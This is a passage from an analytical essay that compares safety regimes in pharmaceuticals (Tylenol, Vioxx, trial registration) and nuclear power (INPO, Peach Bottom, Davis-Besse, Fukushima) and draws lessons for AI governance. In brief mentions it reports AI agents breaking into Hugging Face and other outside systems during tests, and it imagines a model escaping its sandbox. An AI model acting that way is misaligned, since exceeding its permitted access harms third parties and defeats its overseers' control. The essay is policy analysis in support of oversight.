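Officials can reduce this drawback without giving up approval. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later working paper, examines two cases in which the FDA made entry easier or faster. After 2017, lower barriers for generic drugs brought in more manufacturers and reduced prices, and patients gained more from this than they lost from reduced innovation. The paper also credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits.

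### Tylenol: a recall that paid for itself

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson first recalled particular batches, then all Tylenol capsules nationwide on October 5. It expected to spend about $50 million recalling and destroying 22 million packages, and another $50 million on new packaging, advertising and other efforts to win customers back.

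Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35 percent to 8 percent. The company brought the capsules back in November in triple-sealed packages and regained most of the lost share within a year. Business schools have taught the case ever since as proof that a company does well by putting safety first.

Johnson & Johnson had several advantages that most companies in trouble lack. The killer had poisoned the capsules after they left the factory, so the company could recall them without admitting a mistake. Adding seals was cheap, and the medicine didn't have to change. Tylenol products brought in about $450 million a year, so the company spent less than three months' sales to save the brand. The people in danger were its own customers, who could see the new seals. And the FDA soon required tamper-resistant packaging from every manufacturer, so rivals couldn't undercut Johnson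 & Johnson by leaving the seals off.

A purely selfish company would have done much the same, judging by the cost comparison. A better test came in February 1986, when a woman in New York State died from another poisoned Tylenol capsule. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling any over-the-counter medicines in capsules. It could have done so in 1982, but many customers preferred capsules, and the company dropped them only after the cheaper remedy had failed.

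### Do investors punish dangerous products enough?

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, tried to measure how much a recall costs shareholders beyond the expense of the recall itself. For each of 32 drug recalls from 1974 to 1982, they found the earliest date the public could have known of it and measured the loss in share value over the surrounding two weeks, using the same method as the airline studies. They usually estimated the direct cost by multiplying the number of units recalled by the wholesale price.

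Shares of companies that recalled products lost 6.1 percent on average, while the direct cost of a recall averaged only 0.5 percent of the company's value. Share losses were larger when the Wall Street Journal reported the recall or the company withdrew the product indefinitely.

| Kind of drug recall | Number | Average fall in share value |
|---|---|---|
| No Journal story, product stayed on sale | 14 | 3.8% |
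| Journal story, product stayed on sale | 13 | 6.4% |
| Journal story, product withdrawn | 5 | 12.2% |

Johnson & Johnson lost 15.9 percent of its share value, or more than $1 billion, while its direct costs were about $100 million. Jarrell and Peltzman also studied 116 car recalls and estimated a loss of about $200 in share value per car, when General Motors was spending roughly $35 per car on repairs. They attributed most of the difference to lost goodwill and concluded that investors strongly deter companies from selling defective products. They suggested that shareholders' losses might exceed the monetary value of the harm.

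Later payouts weakened the evidence for that last suggestion. Jarrell and Peltzman had full liability costs for only one case, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that A. H. Robins stopped selling in 1974 after some users died. They estimated that it would cost Robins $38 million in 1974 values, including future lawsuits, while the company's shares had lost about $150 million. But by August 1985 Robins had paid about $530 million over 9,500 lawsuits and filed for bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Three years later, a judge approved a plan that provided another $2.475 billion for victims (Los Angeles Times, *Judge OKs A. H. Robins Reorganization Plan*). Discounted at the 10 percent a year that Jarrell and Peltzman used, that fund alone was worth about $650 million in 1974, more than four times the shareholders' loss. Investors had badly underestimated the harm, so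 the 1974 fall in the share price was far too small a penalty.

The results for cars are also in doubt. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined them in a reply and found little evidence of significant losses. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, questioned whether such losses deter managers at all, since deterrence depends on how managers think about the losses beforehand. Boeing's conduct before the 737 MAX crashes supports their doubt.

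Jarrell and Peltzman also found that a drug recall lowered the value of about 50 other drug companies by just over 1 percent on average. They had expected rivals to gain customers and couldn't explain the loss.

In *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, Dranove and Olsen (1994) offered an explanation for the early 1960s, when news of dangerous drugs also lowered share prices across the industry. Sales of other drugs didn't fall, which suggests that the public hadn't lost faith in medicines generally. European companies that sold little in the United States didn't lose share value. Dranove and Olsen inferred that investors expected Congress to make drug testing more expensive. They also found that recalls in the 1970s and 1980s hurt only the company responsible, which contradicts Jarrell and Peltzman's finding that other companies lost value too.

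The Tylenol case fits Dranove and Olsen's explanation. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain's *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992) found that 28 other drug companies lost value around the packaging proceedings, not around the poisonings. The estimated loss of $310 million per company seems too large to be the cost of seals, since Johnson & Johnson expected to spend only $50 million on packaging, advertising and the rest of its recovery. Other news may have affected the shares, but the timing suggests that investors worried more about regulators than about frightened customers.

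### Vioxx: four and a half years of warnings

In 1999, Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach. In March 2000 it received the results of a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but 20 of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 of those taking naproxen. The journal article that November included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, because the other three occurred after a cutoff date for counting heart problems.

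Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts rather than that Vioxx had damaged them. The trial couldn't show which explanation was right because it had no placebo group. Merck considered a trial designed to measure heart risk but didn't carry it out. In September 2001 the FDA warned the company for playing down the heart attacks in its advertising. The FDA couldn't order a label change at that time, so the two negotiated for more than a year before agreeing on a new label in April 2002.

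A placebo-controlled trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon showed that the drug raised cardiovascular risk. Among 2,586 participants, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar problem, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, within about a week of learning this. Its shares fell 27 percent that day, reducing the company's market value by about $27 billion. In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the roughly 27,000 lawsuits over the drug.

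Anyone at Merck could have predicted in 2000 that a dangerous drug would lead to lawsuits and falling shares, but the company kept selling Vioxx. Comparing the costs with the revenue suggests why. Most of the $27 billion fall in share value probably reflected lost future sales. Merck would also have lost those sales by withdrawing Vioxx in 2000, so fear of that loss gave it no reason to act sooner. Delay increased only the cost of the lawsuits. Averaged over the four and a half years after the first results, the settlement comes to about $1.1 billion a year, and legal fees add perhaps another $0.3 billion. Vioxx was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year, most of it profit.

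Delaying the withdrawal of Vioxx may therefore have been profitable even in hindsight, leaving aside the damage to Merck's reputation. In 2000 delay would have looked more attractive still, because Merck could hope that the naproxen explanation was right. Withdrawing Vioxx would also have left the market to Celebrex, a competing drug of the same type.

Investors can make the problem worse. In *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, Kim (2023) compared companies selling the same drug between 2012 and 2017. Like Caskey and Ozel, Kim treated a habit of barely meeting profit forecasts as one sign of short-term pressure. Companies under the most pressure were 48 to 77.5 percent less likely to recall a drug at any given time after reports of side effects. Over the 30 days after a recall, shares of the slowest companies did 7 percentage points worse than those of the fastest. Slow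 companies may have had worse problems to reveal, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

*Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (2002) found that shareholders lost more when a company abandoned a drug in late clinical trials than when it withdrew one already on sale. Managers who care about the share price therefore have little reason to look for problems with a drug before launch.

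Vioxx also shows the limits of approval. Eguiluz and colleagues credit the 1962 law with ensuring that a disaster like thalidomide would not happen again, but David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Trials before approval are often too small or too short to reveal a moderate rise in a common disease. Zhang (2006), in *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*, cites an FDA count of 14 prescription drugs withdrawn since 1996.

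### Making companies register their trials

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for allegedly hiding trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company had run at least five and published one. According to the suit, the unpublished trials failed to show that Paxil helped children and suggested that it might increase suicidal thinking. GlaxoSmithKline settled that August for only $2.5 million, but also agreed to put summaries of its trials online.

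The suit bound only one company, but medical journals extended the change to the others. In September 2004 a group of leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Lancet*, announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005, and sponsors of trials already running had until that September to register them. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on the main American register rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

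A 1997 law had already required companies to register trials for serious diseases, and many had ignored it. The journals had no legal authority, but doctors trust articles in leading journals, so a trial that couldn't appear there was much less useful for selling a drug. Registration also cost very little, and complying put no company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

The journals could make a company reveal that a trial existed, but they couldn't make it publish a disappointing result. In September 2007, Congress required companies to post the results of most trials, usually within a year of finishing, or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. The same law let the FDA order label changes, which might have shortened the argument over Vioxx. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted only 41 percent of results on time, and the FDA had not fined anyone. Companies complied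 more readily with the journals, because the journals were certain to reject their articles if they didn't.

AI developers could adopt something similar with little effort. A developer that runs 20 safety tests can publish the 12 that went well, and outsiders won't know about the other eight. If the developer registered each test beforehand, along with what would count as a failure, outsiders could at least ask what happened in the unpublished tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could make this a condition of membership in the standards body they plan to set up.

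### What AI developers lack

The 1962 law and the journals' rule changed companies' behavior before a product had hurt anyone, because a company that didn't comply couldn't sell its drug or publish its trial. Both also applied to competitors, so a company didn't lose its lead by complying. Johnson & Johnson and Merck each decided alone when to withdraw a product. Johnson & Johnson acted quickly because a recall was in its interest, while Merck waited until it could no longer attribute the evidence of harm to something other than its drug.

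Drug companies can also tolerate the wait for approval because they have patents. A rival can't copy a patented drug while its owner is still testing it, and since 1984 American law has restored part of the patent time lost to testing. AI developers have no comparable protection, since a competitor can release a similar model within months. An approval rule that bound only some developers would therefore make them lose much more of their lead than a drug company does.

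An AI regulator would also have less to measure than a drug regulator. The chemical in a pill stays the same and has a stated use, so researchers can give it to one group but not another and count the heart attacks in each. A general-purpose model has many uses and changes often. The harms that worry people most are also too rare for such a trial. Merck's colon trial could detect a difference of 20 cases among 2,586 people, but no similar trial could measure a one-in-ten-million chance that a user builds a weapon. A regulator would have to judge the developer's safeguards and arguments instead, as in a safety case.

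Concern for their reputations also restrains AI developers less than drug makers, since many of the people a model could hurt aren't customers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that lawsuits may add little to the safety of many products, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already make companies careful. By the same reasoning, lawsuits matter more for frontier AI, where both pressures are weaker. But the families now suing chatbot companies over teenagers' deaths can't run a controlled trial to establish the cause, whereas Merck's own trial in effect provided that evidence for the people who sued it.

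The 1962 law's control over testing is the part that fits AI best. Americans took thalidomide during what Merrell called an experiment, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when they were not for sale. A law that required approval only before release would not have covered either case.

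## Nuclear power: companies that shared one reputation

In 1979 the owners of American nuclear plants concluded that one company's mistakes could hurt them all, and they responded by letting engineers from other companies inspect and grade their plants. Drug companies, by contrast, can keep selling their own products when a rival recalls a drug.

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on health.

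The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, still required other reactors of the same make to shut down that spring for changes. The plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, stayed shut until 1985. Executives at other companies feared that a second accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against the whole industry.

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wanted to alert its other customers, but the company never sent the warning, so the people who needed it didn't get it, as with the TWA crash three years earlier.

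An example with invented figures shows why owners with no accident of their own might act. Suppose 50 companies would each lose $2 billion if another accident closed the industry, and one badly run plant has a 1 percent chance of causing that accident in a given year. The other 49 companies have a combined expected loss of $980 million a year from that plant, while its owner's expected loss from a closure is only $20 million. The other companies would gladly pay to have the plant run better, if they could identify it and get its owner to cooperate.

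### Inspection by one's peers

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. In his history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged this experiment in self-regulation a surprising success. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company with the legal authority to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member since INPO began. In 2007 it had 27 members, about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, nearly all from members' dues. Utility executives filled its board.

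About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team of 15 to 20 people, including engineers and senior reactor operators from other utilities. The team watches maintenance work, tests the crews in a simulator, and judges how the managers lead and whether staff feel free to raise doubts. INPO deliberately sets its standards above the NRC's legal minimum.

The team then reports the plant's strengths and weaknesses and grades it from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The utility must answer each criticism with a plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked. INPO began telling chief executives its overall judgment of their plants in 1983 and later turned that judgment into a number.

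INPO delivers the grade to the chief executive in private, and neither side may publish it. But executives who attended INPO's annual conference in the 1980s said its president showed everyone in the room each company's grade. That would have let industry leaders learn which companies were endangering the rest without the public finding out. INPO's 2007 account mentions only the private briefing.

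If a company ignores its grade, INPO's president goes to the chief executive, then to the board of directors, and INPO can finally suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, it had never done so. Suspension would make it hard for a company to get insurance, because nearly all of the industry's property insurance comes from one mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). A utility therefore can't look for a less demanding insurer. The utilities own NEIL and have told INPO to let NEIL read their inspection reports. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, listed insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account.

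Secrecy is the most debatable part of this design. Engineers speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, much as pilots speak more freely to NASA. But people living near a plant can't learn its grade. INPO encourages plants to show their results to the NRC, and it must make sure that the NRC learns of legally reportable defects. The grade doesn't trigger any government action, though.

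### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, shows how long a determined company could resist. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's directors to tell them what had gone wrong, and John Austin, one of its senior executives, sent a copy of the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Managers reacted so defensively that Pate wrote a special letter, and in April 1986 he traveled to Philadelphia to meet privately with the company's two top executives. The grade improved to 4 that autumn. NRC officials found many of the same faults in 1986 and also raised their concerns privately with the chief executive.

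On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company that ran the plant had placed six General Electric engineers alongside the operators to make them more professional. When the engineers' complaints to managers had no effect, they told the NRC. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer would be in a similar position, and the episode suggests that they need permission to go to a regulator.

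The company still resisted after the shutdown. It blamed the operators, while INPO and a panel of executives from other utilities blamed head office. INPO's inspectors returned in September and gave the plant another rating of 5. The chief executive, J. L. Everett, asked in effect why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation until Pate insisted. INPO's reviewer then read accounts of an entire control room crew asleep at once, and of a single person watching the controls while the reactors were running. Operators had also played video games and held rubber-band fights.

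Pate wrote in a letter of January 11, 1988, that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at head office. He asked for copies to go to the insurer, the other utilities that owned parts of Peach Bottom, the chairman of the NRC and every director. A month later, Philadelphia Electric Company issued its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), in which Everett declared his personal commitment to reform. Within months, he and Austin had left their posts. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

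INPO identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but its private grades and visits didn't fix it. The NRC's order worked because the plant earned no money until the agency was satisfied. At a hearing that September, the NRC's chairman gave the company's executives what his spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give," according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO then influenced which changes would be considered sufficient. Without Pate's letter, the company might have replaced its operators and kept its executives.

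Lack of money doesn't explain the neglect. According to TMIA, a local campaign group, the consumer group Public Citizen found that the company had spent $400 million on repairs at Peach Bottom between 1981 and 1985, more than was spent at any other American plant. A developer's spending on safety may therefore be a poor guide to how safely its staff work.

### A bill for somebody else's accident

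American law also makes nuclear companies pay for one another's accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor accident might cause and companies wouldn't build reactors without more protection. Under the current version, the operator of a large plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With more than 90 reactors, the insurance and these contributions together provide roughly $15 billion. After a serious enough accident, victims don't have to prove that anybody was careless.

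The law limits the companies' liability to that sum and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further harm. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster would cost well over $100 billion, so the American pool would have covered less than 15 percent of that amount. Critics reasonably call the limit a subsidy.

Pooling liability gives each company a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. It also weakens a company's incentive to run its own plants safely, because the owner at fault pays no more per reactor into the pool than the others do, which is about 1 percent of the pool if it owns one reactor. That owner still loses its plant, which is a strong incentive. But pooled liability would work badly without something like INPO, because companies would be paying for risks they couldn't see or reduce.

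Fear of losing their own plants is a much better explanation for why reactor owners founded INPO than the pool, which was too small in 1979 to explain it. Each owner's contribution was then at most $5 million per reactor, and Congress didn't raise the limit to $63 million until 1988.

### Safer plants, and who deserves the credit

Plants became much more reliable and safer after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at constant full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year, according to INPO. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. The NRC's count of significant safety events also fell, from nearly one per reactor each year in the late 1980s to fewer than one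 for every ten reactors by the early 2000s.

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, including better training and control rooms. Operators gained experience, and owners closed some of their worst plants, which raises the average even if no other plant improves. Researchers can't compare members with nonmembers because every American operator joined at the start. Peach Bottom is some evidence that INPO could detect a bad plant early, but weaker evidence that it could fix one without the NRC.

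Many of the improvements also paid for themselves. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Jeff Place, an INPO executive, as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so six a year would cost a plant about $60 million. As with the airlines' joint safety projects, much of this work would not count as a safety shift, because the companies expected to gain from it.

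In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman tested whether the profit motive harms nuclear safety. From the late 1990s, many US states stopped regulating the price of generating electricity, and utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's roughly 100 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Under the old rules, a utility could usually recover its costs from its customers. The new owners kept whatever they saved, and some officials feared they would cut spending on safety.

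Hausman compared changes in safety at reactors that changed hands with changes over the same period at those that didn't. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule or INPO's inspections. She looked at fires, events that could start an accident, serious NRC enforcement actions and two measures of workers' radiation exposure. She found no sign that safety got worse, and by some measures it may have improved. The reactors that changed hands also produced more electricity. A related study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that the gain was about 10 percent and came mainly from reactors spending less time shut down.

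The likely reason is that many faults that threaten safety also stop a reactor from running. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $1 million a day, so an owner paid at market prices has good reason to prevent breakdowns. The sold plants may have differed from the others in ways the comparison couldn't adjust for, but this is less worrying because state law had a large influence on which plants were sold.

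Hausman's results cover frequent, smaller failures, and a company could do well on those while neglecting the risk of a rare disaster. How well profit aligns with safety also depends on the technology. A reactor with a faulty pump stops making money, but an AI model that has learned to break out of its sandbox can keep answering customers' questions.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

Profit and safety conflict when a plant has to shut down to look for a problem. In 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse and similar plants to check by the end of the year for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the spring. They compromised on a date of February 16, 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid. Only a lining less than half an inch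 thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

The extra weeks of operation were worth perhaps $30 million, if the plant sold its power at $30 a megawatt-hour. The repairs and the two-year shutdown that followed cost about $600 million. A purely selfish owner that knew about the hole would have shut the plant down at once. Like Boeing's managers before the 737 MAX crashes, FirstEnergy's managers didn't think the danger was real, and they had let their concern for production discourage them from looking for it.

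INPO's inspectors had visited the plant repeatedly while the acid was eating into the lid. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced its decision to let the company wait. So both layers of oversight failed at the same time, and for about the same reason. INPO afterward called the case a "defining moment" for the industry. It had managers at every American plant study what happened, and in 2004 the industry wrote down principles for putting safety before production.

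The model failed worse at Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. Its chairman and president resigned, and it temporarily shut all 17 of its reactors. The Japanese industry set up its own version of INPO in 2005. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami more than 15 meters high could strike Fukushima, where the defenses were designed for less than 6 meters. Managers asked for further study and didn't build a higher wall. A tsunami about 15 meters high hit the plant in March 2011, and three reactors melted down.

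By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had shut down, including those of utilities that had done nothing wrong. Yet the other utilities hadn't restrained TEPCO, the largest company and longtime leader of the industry. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a weak inspection body had no strong government agency to back it. Shared danger gives companies a reason to police one another, but the Japanese case suggests that they may still not do it.

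American critics feared something similar at home. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to the industry and left it to regulate itself. The NRC and INPO remain close. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) noted that the NRC's chairman appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025. Their closeness may help them share information, but the Davis-Besse case shows why it worries outsiders.

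### The newcomers

INPO now faces companies that didn't go through the Three Mile Island accident. In April 2026, nine companies were in a federal program to get new kinds of reactors running quickly, but only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Few of the others refused outright. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Several others gave no clear answer.

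Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that a business questions anything that doesn't directly add to its profits. Established utilities have seen INPO's advice keep their plants running, while a startup with no plant sees mostly paperwork. Some of INPO's methods were also designed for large conventional reactors, so startups can reasonably question whether those methods suit their own.

In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a full member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). The company had started building a plant in Wyoming three months earlier. The timing is mildly encouraging because it suggests that other startups may join once they have something to lose. But TerraPower was already in the supplier program, so it wasn't one of the companies that had stayed out.

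The timing is still bad, because the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." If the government relies more on this voluntary body while new companies stay outside it, the least experienced operators may get the least supervision. An accident at one of their plants would still endanger the companies that had joined.

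### Could AI developers build their own institute?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission studied INPO and recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. It reasoned that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members," as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, wanted the body to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority," according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside its main lobbying group. INPO doesn't lobby, because it believes that promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility.

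The closest equivalent to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes advice on good practice and supports safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. This agreement resembles INPO's exchange of operating experience and could be valuable. Anthropic's models first broke into outside systems during tests in April 2026. If Anthropic had noticed and told the other members, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments before July.

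But the Forum has not announced any inspections or grades like INPO's, so its members can take part without learning which of them is the most dangerous. It also has no insurer or regulator to act on the results.

| Condition | American nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 27 INPO members in 2007 | A handful of American developers, plus Chinese rivals |
| Shared fate | One accident could close every plant | Partial: new laws could bind everyone, but customers can switch |
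| Little direct competition | Mostly regional monopolies until the late 1990s | Intense competition |
| Credible regulator | The NRC can close a plant | European officials can withdraw a model; no American agency licenses them |
| Insurer with leverage | One mutual covers nearly everyone | None |

AI developers share only some of the consequences of one another's accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress promoted a bill that would have affected all of them. But a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, so one developer's accident may bring its rivals more customers. When American officials restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, its rivals kept selling theirs. A law could give developers a stronger common interest by suspending similar models everywhere after a serious accident, as the NRC did with similar reactors in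 1979. Such a law would also punish careful companies and give every developer another reason to hide its failures.

A shared reputation alone doesn't make companies careful, because each can rely on the others to prevent what Trout calls an "AI Three Mile Island." The nuclear utilities Rees describes solved the same problem by inspecting one another, which let them identify the companies that weren't doing their share.

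Competition is the most difficult obstacle. Utilities in different regions could lend one another engineers because they didn't compete for customers. They continued after some of them began to compete, which suggests that a monopoly isn't essential, but they sold identical electricity and had few secrets that would help a rival take their customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems would learn things worth billions of dollars. Hatz describes research by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technology requires great trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An AI institute would probably need permanent inspectors who don't work for any developer, perhaps from organizations such as METR.

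Trout proposes compulsory mutual insurance, which would supply the missing insurer and give developers a reason to admit inspectors. If those inspectors could check who had slowed down, the companies' pledges to slow down if their rivals do would be easier to believe. But the companies might keep the mutual's coverage too small to matter.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could grow into an institute of this kind. I would be wary of copying all of INPO's secrecy. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5, and the people living nearby knew nothing about the grade. An AI institute could keep good and middling grades private, so that engineers would still speak openly, and automatically send the worst grades to a regulator. That would accomplish little in the United States today, because no American agency has a general power to order a halt to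 an unsafe training run.

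## How long a change lasts

A company usually shifts toward safety when a few executives decide to under heavy public attention, but the change lasts only if many people keep devoting resources to it for years after that attention fades. A good safety record is a common reason for relaxing precautions. The NRC, for example, plans to inspect nuclear plants less often because their record is good.

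A change can lapse even if nobody decides that safety matters less. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year. Just after an accident, its managers believe that without the safeguard they would have a 10 percent chance each year of another accident, costing $1 billion. The safeguard then seems to save $100 million a year. If they lower their estimate of the chance by a fifth after every year without an accident, the apparent saving falls to $51 million after three years and $41 million after four, so they drop the safeguard. The danger may not have changed, because the safeguard may be what prevented accidents in those years.

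An incident can start a change without keeping it going. To last, the change has to continue after managers stop worrying.

### Getting used to a warning sign

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2016) traced how NASA had come to accept the problem with the seals.

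Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's seals on several flights before Challenger, although the design was supposed to prevent this. Engineers studied the damage and made repairs, and the shuttle kept coming back. NASA began to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". When people depart from a standard and no harm follows, the departure becomes the new standard, and the next departure seems small by comparison.

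On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier launch. On that flight, gas had got past one seal and only the backup had held. NASA managers challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off at 36°F.

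Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the managers' actions were "completely consistent with NASA rules", though she had expected to find them breaking rules. If she is right, stricter enforcement of those rules would not have stopped the launch.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, and O-rings never destroyed another shuttle. But in 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. NASA hardly investigated because the mission had succeeded, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The next year, damage from loose insulation destroyed Columbia and killed another seven people. The joint repair had lasted, but 17 years after Challenger, NASA's managers were again treating a safe return as evidence of safety.

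### Drift under cost and workload

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He described work as bounded by three limits: financial failure, excessive workload, and accidents. Managers push work away from the financial limit and employees look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work closer to an accident. People notice a loss or an exhausting week immediately, but they may not notice how close they are to an accident until it happens.

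Backup safeguards can hide a drift away from safety. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous events a year and three independent safeguards, each of which misses one event in ten. All three will miss the same event, causing an accident, about once a century. If a manager removes one safeguard, accidents will happen about once a decade, so the manager will probably see no harm for several years. Removing another would raise the rate to about one accident a year.

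Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. People responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He thought campaigns for a better "safety culture" would help only as long as they continued, because the pressure to save time and money never stops. He preferred to show people where the danger begins and let them practice working near that point. AI developers would find this advice hard to follow because they often don't know where the danger begins.

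Rasmussen's evidence came mainly from accident investigations, not from measurements of companies over time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift he described in a computer simulation, but it is built on his assumptions, so it shows only that they are consistent. The acid leak at Davis-Besse also fits his account, though fitting a theory to an accident afterward is easier than predicting one.

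### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers face the conditions that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes. These conditions are pressure to produce, treating past success as evidence of safety, internal divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. The paper cites as evidence safety researchers who resigned and safety frameworks that developers write and enforce themselves.

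The argument is plausible, but the evidence is weak. All three historical cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organizations under the same pressures avoid it. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies, which found the pattern in every industry it covered, but the review has much the same limitation because it collected studies that applied Vaughan's idea. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts could describe companies learning under difficult conditions.

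One proposed test of whether companies are learning or drifting is to look at what precedes revisions to their safety policies. Companies that are learning would revise them after new information about safety, while companies that are drifting would loosen them after competitive events. The evidence from the few revisions so far is mixed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because of competition, while OpenAI began requiring safety cases after its agents attacked another company.

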